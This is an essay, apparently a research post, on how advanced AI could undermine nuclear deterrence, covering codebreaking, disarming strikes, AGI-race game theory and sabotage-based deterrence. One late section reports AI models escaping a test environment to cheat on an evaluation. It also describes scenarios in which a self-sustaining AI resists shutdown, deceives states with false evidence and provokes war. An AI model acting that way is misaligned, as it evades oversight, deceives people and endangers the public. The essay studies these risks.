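A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, by quickly factoring the large numbers it relies on. So in August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published new standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST chose them because no known attack was fast enough to break them, even with a quantum computer, but nobody has proved that a better attack cannot exist.

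AI could make the search for better attacks much cheaper. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) compare two ways of looking for a faster factoring method. A team of half a dozen experts might spend about a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of these ideas would be worthless, but only one has to succeed, and factoring methods are easy to check.

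AI might find ways to break codes that people have failed to break. Pruet and colleagues warn that such breakthroughs could let an enemy fake messages and cause a crisis to escalate. The designs of nuclear command systems are secret, so outsiders cannot say how exposed they are to such attacks.

None of this affects random codes that the sender and receiver already share. Suppose an order is a single digit, and the sender adds a secret random digit to it and transmits only the last digit of the sum. An enemy who intercepts a 7 learns nothing about the order, because each of the ten possible orders would produce a 7 with some secret digit, and all the secret digits are equally likely. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this method is perfectly secret if the secret digits are random, never reused, and as numerous as the digits in the message. To prevent forgery, the sender and receiver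 can agree on a random 12-digit code for each order. A forger's single guess at the code would have a one in a trillion chance of being right, however intelligent the forger is.

The codes do have to be truly random. A computer's ordinary random number generator calculates its output from a starting value, such as the time on the clock. An AI that worked out the starting value could reconstruct the whole code table, but it could not do this with a table made from a physical source of randomness. With truly random codes, Fearon's suggestion holds up well against better mathematics, but an enemy could still steal the table, bribe someone who has it, or stop the message from arriving by jamming it or cutting cables.

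### Would these limits bind a superintelligence?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He expects it to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition defeat Iraq's huge army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths and at least 20,000 Iraqi deaths. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. In his view, better sensors would find the enemy's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors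 for every enemy missile.

With a generation's lead in technology, the coalition defeated Iraq's army in the open desert in the Gulf War. That victory is a poor guide to disarming strikes, because it didn't require destroying every Iraqi weapon. The coalition also tried to find and destroy Iraq's few dozen mobile Scud missile launchers, and it controlled the air almost completely. Yet the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that coalition aircraft had destroyed even one.

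Hendrycks and colleagues are more tentative. They distinguish AI weapons that would let a state dominate others but leave nuclear deterrence in place from weapons that would give it a "strategic monopoly" by neutralizing other states' nuclear arsenals. A "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, would be a step towards such a monopoly. They also allow for superweapons that nobody can foresee today.

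Fearon responds to the possibility of unforeseen weapons by comparing a debate in which AI can do anything physics allows to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Fearon also argues that no policy could protect against every imaginable threat. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people speculating whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

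This is a good objection to the parts of Fearon's case that rely on today's engineering, but some of the limits he describes do not depend on how clever the attacker is. The last column below is a judgement about each limit.

| Fearon's limit | How an attacker might get round it | Would it bind a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices, such as where a launcher goes next | Watch the launcher after the choice | Yes, until someone acts on the choice |
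| Too little information about hidden weapons | Build better sensors or recruit spies | Only while the information is missing |
| No full test of a disarming strike | Rely on simulations and tests of single parts | Partly, because leaders still have to trust the result |
| Decoys and other means of delivery | Learn to recognise or intercept them | Depends on how fast each side improves |
| Command systems cut off from outside networks | Deceive, bribe or threaten the people who run them | Weakly |

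Fearon concedes that he is "not sure what could be done" if AI could quickly brainwash or extort the people in a command system. He thinks such powers are fanciful, and that a world with them would have worse problems than nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need such powers, since ordinary bribery and deception have compromised well-guarded secrets before.

The lack of a full test would restrain leaders even if the superintelligence were right. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to be certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Suppose the system puts the chance of a successful strike at 99 percent, but the president sees a one in five chance that China has fooled it, in which case the strike would fail. The president's estimate should then be 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 percent, which is below the 91 percent threshold.

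### Whether defenders can adapt in time

Nearly all the reassuring arguments assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, those states face what he calls a window of vulnerability.

Defenders usually adapt slowly. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take ten years. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade of research would then produce a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the twelve submarines had sailed, the science would have advanced more than it otherwise would over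 the class's whole planned life.

Attackers also need time to turn research into equipment, and rivals can often see them do it. They cannot easily hide a vast network of satellites or tens of thousands of interceptors, so a rival would probably have years of warning. But a state could start using better software for analysing existing intelligence without anyone outside noticing. A surprise is therefore most likely to come from software that locates mobile launchers or breaks into command systems. Software alone is much less likely to expose submarines, since finding them probably requires new sensors too.

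A defender that must act quickly has other options, but they are dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, in case drones killed its leader. More nuclear states might build dead-hand systems, which fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a coded signal. A weaker state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory. The explosion might cause a nuclear winter, and the enemy's missile defences could not stop it.

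Each of these measures would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Winter-Levy gives less dramatic examples, in which drivers of mobile launchers might have to go faster and commanders might send fewer messages to avoid interception. Generous and colleagues prefer that states prepare many different means of retaliation, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, but they admit this could start an arms race.

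### How a strike that would fail can still start a war

A disarming strike does not have to be possible to be dangerous, because leaders act on what they believe. In the earlier payoff example (a gain of 10 for disarming the enemy, and a loss of 100 for failing or for being attacked first), suppose a leader thinks the chance of an enemy attack is r. Striking first looks better once its chance of success is above

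(1 − r) × 100/110.

If the chance of an enemy attack, r, is 50 percent, as before, the threshold is 45 percent, so the president who was 79 percent confident now has a reason to strike. If r is 80 percent, the threshold is 18 percent. A leader who is fairly sure that war is coming might therefore order a strike with a four in five chance of failing.

AI can raise r even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. Suppose state B sees state A building new sensors and wrongly concludes that A will soon be able to disarm it. B puts its missiles on alert. A sees the alert, thinks B may be about to attack, and puts its own forces on alert. Both now have more reason to strike first, although neither could disarm the other.

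B might also decide to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. Pimpale expects more states to rely on this policy, known as launch on warning, if they believe that AI threatens their arsenals, whether or not it does. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm occurs once every 20 years. If B plans to absorb an attack before responding, perhaps one such alarm in 1,000 would lead to a launch, for an annual risk of 0.005 percent. If B plans to launch on warning, the share might be one in 20, which raises the annual risk fiftyfold to 0.25 percent. Podvig's reassuring view of Petrov's 1983 alarm rests largely on Soviet plans to absorb an attack first, and fear of AI could lead states to abandon such plans.

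A partly successful strike creates a similar danger. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is of little use, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. The US government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI could reliably reduce the damage from retaliation from 100 units to 20, attacking would still be worse than waiting in peacetime, but it would be better in a crisis once the chance of an enemy attack passed 20 percent. Whether a loss of 20 is acceptable is a political judgment, and a rival cannot be sure how a frightened leader would make it.

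### Three possible outcomes

Nuclear deterrence could survive AI by becoming more dangerous.

| Outcome | What would bring it about | Most relevant part of the nuclear record |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence holds | Defenders see the threat coming and adapt with safe measures | The 60 years since both superpowers had secure arsenals |
| Deterrence holds after a dangerous adjustment | States restore their second strike by building more weapons, launching on warning or delegating authority | The years before the mid-1960s, when arsenals were vulnerable and crises frequent |
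| Deterrence fails | One state gains the ability to disarm another, and trusts it, before the other can respond | The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 |

States seem most likely to adjust to AI in a dangerous way, by building up their arsenals. Fearon, who is among the most confident that deterrence will survive, accepts that states may have to rearm to restore it and that this could bring new dangers. Winter-Levy thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible, but he too expects something like an arms race. According to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their nuclear forces to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents. AI is not the only reason for these upgrades.

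A failure of deterrence seems less likely, because it requires a large lead, a slow or unaware defender, and a leader willing to trust an untested plan. A very rapid jump to superintelligence would make the first two much more likely. Failure would not necessarily mean war, since a state that knew it could be disarmed might give in. Winter-Levy takes some comfort from the United States not using its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. But the United States had few bombs then and could not have destroyed the Soviet army with them, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a state that could disarm a rival within hours would act.

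The long peace is therefore most reassuring about the outcome in which AI changes the least. If AI forces a dangerous adjustment, the carry-over weight w should be high for the years of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises and lower for the calmer decades after both superpowers had made their arsenals secure.

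## How superintelligence differs from a single absolute weapon

If AI powers tried to deter one another with superintelligence, and not just with the nuclear weapons they already have, the threat would be much less definite. The title of Brodie's 1946 collection, *The Absolute Weapon*, suited the nuclear bomb, which does one terrible thing and which hardly anything can stop.

Karp and Zamiska leave the threat behind AI deterrence vague, but one is not hard to imagine. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers devastating cyberattacks and new "wonder weapons", and Rendall and colleagues mention new biological weapons. If two states could each do such harm to the other and neither could prevent it, they would be mutually vulnerable, much as nuclear powers are. This vulnerability could keep the peace only if roughly the same six conditions held: (1) survivable retaliation,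 (2) known and lasting capabilities, (3) an identifiable attacker, (4) leaders who fear the loss, (5) time to decide and (6) a status quo both can live with. The table gives a judgement of how each difference affects these conditions.

| How AI differs from nuclear weapons | Conditions it weakens | Conditions it may strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| It is a general capability | 1, 2 | None |
| It has had no Hiroshima | 4 | None |
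| It keeps improving, perhaps very fast | 2, 5, 6 | None |
| Private firms build it | 3, 6 | None |
| People can copy or steal it | 3 | 1, 6 |
| It may act against its owners | 3, 4 | None |

### Six differences

**A general capability.** A state can count its enemy's missiles and work out roughly what they would do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore go to war, each believing it would probably win. A secret cyberweapon is also hard to use as a threat, because an enemy who learns how it works can close the hole it depends on. Unlike Waltz's missiles, AI systems fight each other, since one can look for holes in a network while another closes them. The state with the better system may leave its enemy unable to retaliate.

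The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb would do to a city. AI has had no such demonstration, and according to several works that Hatz reviews, there is no comparable agreement about its dangers. Leaders may not fear retaliation of a kind they have never seen. The shock of the bomb also made radical ideas respectable for a few years, including the American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

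**Continuous improvement.** In a race to improve AI, a state content with today's balance may expect a worse one next year, and any estimate of a rival's abilities soon goes out of date. Fast progress also gives leaders less time to understand a new capability before they have to respond to it.

**Private builders.** Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, but companies lead the development of AI. Other states may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A commercial product could therefore alarm a foreign government as if it were a new weapon. If a company's system did serious damage abroad, the victim would have to decide whether to blame the company or its government.

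**Copying and theft.** A thief can steal an AI model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces, whereas stealing a warhead requires physically moving it. More groups could then carry out the same attack, making it harder to identify the attacker. Copying also helps defenders, because a state can store its models in many places so that no single strike would destroy them all. It would still need working computers to run them, and large data centres are easy to find.

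Unlike a missile, an AI system may pursue aims that its owners did not intend. If it does, threatening the owners may not restrain it.

These differences do not rule out AI deterrence. A state could threaten to answer an AI attack with nuclear weapons, but that would be nuclear deterrence applied to a new kind of attack. The argument that states could deter one another with AI capabilities alone has to rest on threats that nobody has tested.

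### When a worse disaster does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses two formulas to argue that a worse disaster deters states in a nuclear standoff but not in a race to AGI.

In the nuclear standoff, a first strike costs I to mount and succeeds with probability π. Success is worth V to the attacker, and failure brings retaliation that costs D. A state that waits gets 0, because a secure second strike keeps the peace. Attacking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I on average, so it beats waiting only if V is above

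V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

This threshold rises with D.

In the AGI race, V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of developing and deploying it, and π is the probability that it does what its developers intend. With probability 1 − π, it causes a disaster that costs each state D, including a state that built nothing. S is the share of V that goes to the second mover. The two states then get:

- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
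- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above

I/[(1 − 2S)π],

and D does not appear in that formula at all.

The table uses invented numbers: I is 10, π is 0.8, S is 0, and the last three columns assume a prize of 100.

| Cost of disaster, D (illustration) | Prize that justifies a nuclear strike | Prize that justifies racing to AGI | A leads | A follows | Nobody builds AGI |
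|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 | +50 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 262.5 | 12.5 | −130 | −200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,512.5 | 12.5 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 0 |

In every row, A does better by 70 if it leads than if it follows. In the lower two rows, A expects a net loss even if it leads, so both states would be better off if nobody built AGI. This is the "suicide region", in which rational states race towards an outcome that is worse for them than no race. With D at 1,000, the region covers every prize between 12.5 and 262.5, and it widens as D grows.

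### What the model takes for granted

The result depends on B building AGI whatever A does. If A could count on B to stop, A would stop too, because in the middle row it would be choosing between −130 for building AGI and 0 for a world without it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by someone who teaches philosophy, compares this situation to a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to give up. By the post's calculation, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that expects its rival to pause should also pause once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly describes the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust.

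The two analyses could use the same numbers in the table and still differ on what A should expect B to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is about a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. The size of the disaster can still deter states if they can make a credible agreement first, but not if each is sure the other will go ahead.

The model also assumes that A's decision to wait leaves the danger unchanged. That is doubtful, because in the same model AGI gets safer as developers spend more time on safety research. If B slowed down because A was waiting, π might rise from 0.8 to 0.9. In the middle row, A would then lose 100 by following and 130 by leading, so it should wait. A worse disaster would then strengthen the case for waiting, as it does in a nuclear standoff.

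But the danger could also push A toward racing. Suppose A thinks B is careless, and that B's AGI would be safe with a probability of only 0.7. Following now gives A an expected loss of 300, so the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170. If D were 10,000, the advantage would be 1,070. A state that thinks its rival is careless will therefore race harder the more it fears a disaster. Leaders of several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise build AGI first.

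A disaster that served as a warning, as Hiroshima did, might therefore restrain states less than people hope. It would raise their estimate of D, but D cancels out if everything else stays the same, and each state might conclude that its rival was the careless one. The disaster could still help if it persuaded governments to change the payoffs through an agreement. A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system would not cancel out, and in that respect would resemble nuclear retaliation.

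### If the second mover keeps something

The assumption that the second mover is left with nothing seems too strong, but relaxing it does less than one might expect. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the prize that justifies racing only rises from 12.5 to 25. With a prize of 100, racing remains the better choice until the follower's share passes about 44 percent. To close the suicide region completely when D is 1,000, the share would have to be

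S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D] = 200/410,

or about 49 percent. The second mover would need almost half.

The size of the prize matters more, and it may be smaller than people fear. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. If Fearon is right that a nuclear arsenal would still protect the loser, the prize, V, is smaller, and in this example no state would race if V were below 12.5.

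Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the second mover a positive payoff because it can adopt the technology once someone else has developed it. Each country in their model chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Both tend to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks, while greater risks make cooperation more stable, though the countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

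The leading state could also promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint and identify two obstacles. A state that would face serious consequences for breaking its promise today may face few once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful, and the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or lose office. They still think restraint might work, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it. A little reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war. The Cold War offers some support, since the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some of its ability to win a nuclear war.

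### How long a lead might last

The winner of an AI race cannot take everything if its rivals soon catch up. Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's key ideas despite its extreme secrecy. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concluded from this that AI ideas would leak even under equally strict security, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

Unlike bombs, AI models leak their capabilities to rivals because companies sell access to them. Rivals can use this access for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses six Chinese companies of sending American models millions of requests, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came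 from. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says that it gave them "significantly shorter AI development timelines".

The agencies had an interest in presenting Chinese progress as copying. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. So the two governments disagree mainly about whether the practice is legitimate and how much Chinese companies have gained from it, and much less about whether one model can be trained on another's outputs.

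Estimates of the American lead in AI have fluctuated widely. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. Later that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests. The Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why American models are ahead again"; 祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the new tests and the best American model 65. One Chinese model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old tests fell sharply on the new ones.

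These figures measure different things, so they don't show that China suddenly fell behind. But they illustrate how hard it is to tell who is ahead, which makes condition 2 harder to meet. During the Cold War, a change in how analysts scored missiles could not have made one side's arsenal look a third weaker within weeks.

Distillation also has limits. It needs a released model, so a secret government project could get further ahead. A follower that learns mainly from the leader's outputs also tends to stay behind. 祁 adds that American companies are now trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading, and suggests that AI systems that help improve AI may be part of the reason the gap has reopened.

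Even a short lead could matter if progress is fast. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. If AI made research ten times faster, nine months would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress, almost twice as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted. But Rendall and colleagues note that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before use, which would give rivals time to catch up.

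Rough parity could therefore last. It would ease the fear that the winner will take everything, but would not necessarily make the race safer. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

### More tests in each year

Calendar years may be a poor unit for applying the record of nuclear peace to AI, because technology could change much more in each year. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of those who answered gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

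New technology can test deterrence by changing what each side could gain from an attack or what it fears from waiting. If a century of such changes arrived in ten years, keeping the peace for that decade would require deterrence to pass about as many tests as it once would have in a century. Governments would also have less time to learn between tests. The superpowers took 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test to agree on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. At ten times the speed, the technological change of those 23 years would take a little over two.

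The argument applies only to crises that technology causes. Of Bunn's four nuclear crises, arguably only the one over Cuba grew out of a change in weapons. The others were about Berlin, Ukraine and Kashmir, and faster research would not obviously have produced more of them. The table starts from four crises in 77 years, with an assumed 2 percent risk of war in each, and makes some share of them ten times as frequent.

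| Share of crises that speeds up (illustration) | Crises expected in 20 years | Chance of war in 20 years | Highest reasonable weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2% | 1 |
| One quarter | 3.4 | 7% | 0.31 |
| Half | 5.7 | 11% | 0.18 |
| All | 10.4 | 19% | 0.10 |

The last column is the number of crises per year in the nuclear era divided by the number per year with advanced AI. If a year with advanced AI contains 3.25 times as many crises as a nuclear year did, each nuclear year counts as at most about 0.31 of a year of evidence, even if AI deterrence works just as well in each crisis. The other differences lower the weight w further, so 0.1 or less seems more reasonable than 0.5 for the claim that AI capabilities deter one another.

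AI might also make crises rarer. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could help to monitor arms control agreements, reduce misjudgements and let states make binding commitments. Faster AI progress does not guarantee these benefits, though, and states could not rely on them without trusting each other's systems.

### An AI that nobody can deter

All of this assumes that states control their AI. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. Strategists know the first two from earlier arms races. The third has no nuclear counterpart, because an arsenal cannot resist being switched off.

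Their argument starts with training, where developers reward a system for what it does but cannot easily tell why it does it. Many goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down. A very capable system with the wrong goal might therefore resist its owners without being hostile to people. Nobody knows how likely this is. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded from the evidence that year that it is hard to be very confident either that the danger is large or that it does not exist.

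Deterrence offers little protection against a misaligned AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die*, argues that deterrence works on states because they have cities, people and industries to lose, and that a misaligned AI has none of these. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Gunitsky asks how anyone could have deterred them beforehand. Threatening to switch a system off works only if the system expects the punishment and cares about continuing to run, and even then, copies on other servers would weaken the threat.

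Gunitsky finds a better parallel in civilian governments' relationship with their armies, which also have to be powerful to be useful. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and split up the command, which makes the army safer for them but worse at fighting. Restricting an AI system similarly makes it safer but less capable, and a state in a race will be reluctant to do that. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

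A long peace between AI powers would not show that the danger of losing control of AI had passed, since states could deter each other perfectly while their systems became harder to control. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent, and they warn that apparent success in controlling AI could do the same. But rivals have a common interest in keeping AI under control, because no state gains from another losing control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and methods for controlling AI may be worth sharing for the same reason.

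An AI system that escaped control could also turn states against each other. Strategists call a nuclear war that a third party provokes a "catalytic war", usually with a smaller state or a terrorist group in mind. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that the third party could now be an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own computing and so keeps running without human help.

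Such a system could start a crisis between two nuclear powers without having access to nuclear weapons or aiming to cause a war. If the two were tightening the rules on the computers it runs on, it might try to distract them, for instance by attacking one and making the other look responsible. In another of Panda's scenarios, an AI poses online as an independent analyst and builds a record of accurate reports on one state's missiles. During a crisis it publishes false evidence that the state has moved its warheads, and the rival's intelligence service believes it. Panda acknowledges that this scenario assumes the rival has no equally capable AI checking the evidence.

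The scenarios are speculative, but they expose a problem with condition 3. Suppose that one in five serious cyberattacks comes from an AI acting on its own, and that the victim has no other evidence about who was responsible. If the victim retaliates against its main rival every time, it will be wrong at least once in five. If it waits until it is 90 percent sure, it will never retaliate, and the rival can attack freely and blame a runaway AI.

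In 1995, a third party, Norway, accidentally alarmed Russia by launching a rocket, but Russia could tell from radar within minutes that it was not a threat. Investigators may need weeks to trace a cyberattack, and a crisis may be over before they finish.

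## Deterring a dash for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Panda fears that an attack on a country's computers could start a war, but supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope that the threat of such attacks could prevent one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, argue that no great power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect threatened states to disable such a project before it succeeds, and they think leaders who foresee this will not attempt one.

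Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that a recursion could turn a small lead into one that no rival could close.

Under the proposal, a state would start by spying on the rival's project and could go on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with the training of a model. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to stop.

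To keep the standoff stable, governments would discuss which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond to them. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a dash. Eventually they would inspect one another's data centres with the help of AI.

### What changes from mutual assured destruction

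Like MAD, MAIM assumes that each side holds back because it is vulnerable to the other. But under MAD, a state strikes only after the other attacks, whereas under MAIM it strikes a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, which stayed peaceful because neither side could launch a successful first strike.

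Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They call the parallel a teaching aid, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. MAD has lasted for decades, but they think MAIM only has to hold off a dash for superintelligence for some years, until states have better ways of checking on one another.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which makes an act not worth taking even if it succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works by punishment, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works mostly by denial, which has to be much more reliable than punishment.

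In the earlier payoff example, a 10 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter a first strike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dash for superintelligence uses resources worth 10 and gains 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage stops it with probability s, the dash has an expected value of 100(1 − s) − 10, so sabotage deters it only when s is above 90 percent. At 80 percent, the dash is still worth trying unless failure brings a further loss of more than 12.5. That loss would have to come from attacks on something other than the project, which are the most dangerous part of the escalation ladder.

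The six conditions of nuclear deterrence need some translation before they fit MAIM. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Condition | What it becomes under MAIM | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survivable retaliation | A state can sabotage a project even if its rival tries to protect it | Partly, while frontier AI needs huge data centres |
| 2. Known and lasting capabilities | Each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence | Poorly |
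| 3. An identifiable attacker | Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who did it | Mostly not needed |
| 4. Leaders who fear the loss | Leaders fear sabotage more than they value the attempt | Weakly, if they would lose only the project |
| 5. Time to decide | A dash is visible for long enough to stop it | Disputed |
| 6. A status quo both can live with | A state that holds back is safe from attack and from being overtaken | Only with good monitoring |

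Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM depends less than MAD on knowing who attacked. But a victim who has to guess may hit back at the wrong country.

### False alarms and missed projects

Outsiders can see data centres, chips and power stations, but not the better algorithms that also improve AI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. A government could equally suspect a dash that isn't happening, for example when a rival is stockpiling chips only to expand its cloud services.

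An example with invented numbers shows how such errors change the incentive to strike. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that state A is making a dash. State B's spies detect a real dash 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Over 100 years, B would on average get eight true alarms and nine false ones, and miss two dashes. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 8/17, or about 47 percent.

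Suppose also that A's success would do B 100 units of harm, that sabotage stops a real dash 70 percent of the time, and that striking exposes B to 30 units of harm from retaliation and the risk of war. Striking is worthwhile if the chance of a dash is above 30/(0.7 × 100), or 43 percent. B should strike after every alarm, even though more than half of its strikes will hit harmless projects. If B expects A's success to do it 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 4.3 percent.

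| Dashes missed | False alarms | Chance of a dash after an alarm | Chance of a dash without an alarm | B's best choice if A's success costs it 100 | B's best choice if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 90% | 2.2% | Strike after an alarm | Strike after an alarm |
| 20% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% | Strike after an alarm | Strike after an alarm |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% | Never strike | Strike after an alarm |
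| 50% | 10% | 36% | 5.8% | Never strike | Strike every year |

When the stakes are moderate, bad intelligence makes B hold back, so A can make a dash without fear of a strike. When the stakes are very high, bad intelligence can instead push B to strike. In the bottom row, B's spies miss so much that a year without an alarm is no longer reassuring, and B does better by striking even when no alarm has sounded.

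A also has less reason to hold back. In the second row, the chance that B both notices a dash and stops it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, far below the 90 percent needed in the earlier example. Holding back does not make A safe, since B attacks in 10 percent of the years when A has done nothing. If B strikes every year, A gains nothing by holding back, and condition 6 fails completely.

Arnold adds that each side may strike because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the errors. The top row of the table supports their view that better information helps. But Abecassis thinks the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, and without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. The state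 could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but he thinks that would be unprecedented.

Inspectors would also need enough time. Critics think a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If the critics are right, B may have to act on the first alarm, before it can check whether it is real.

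### No clear line to cross

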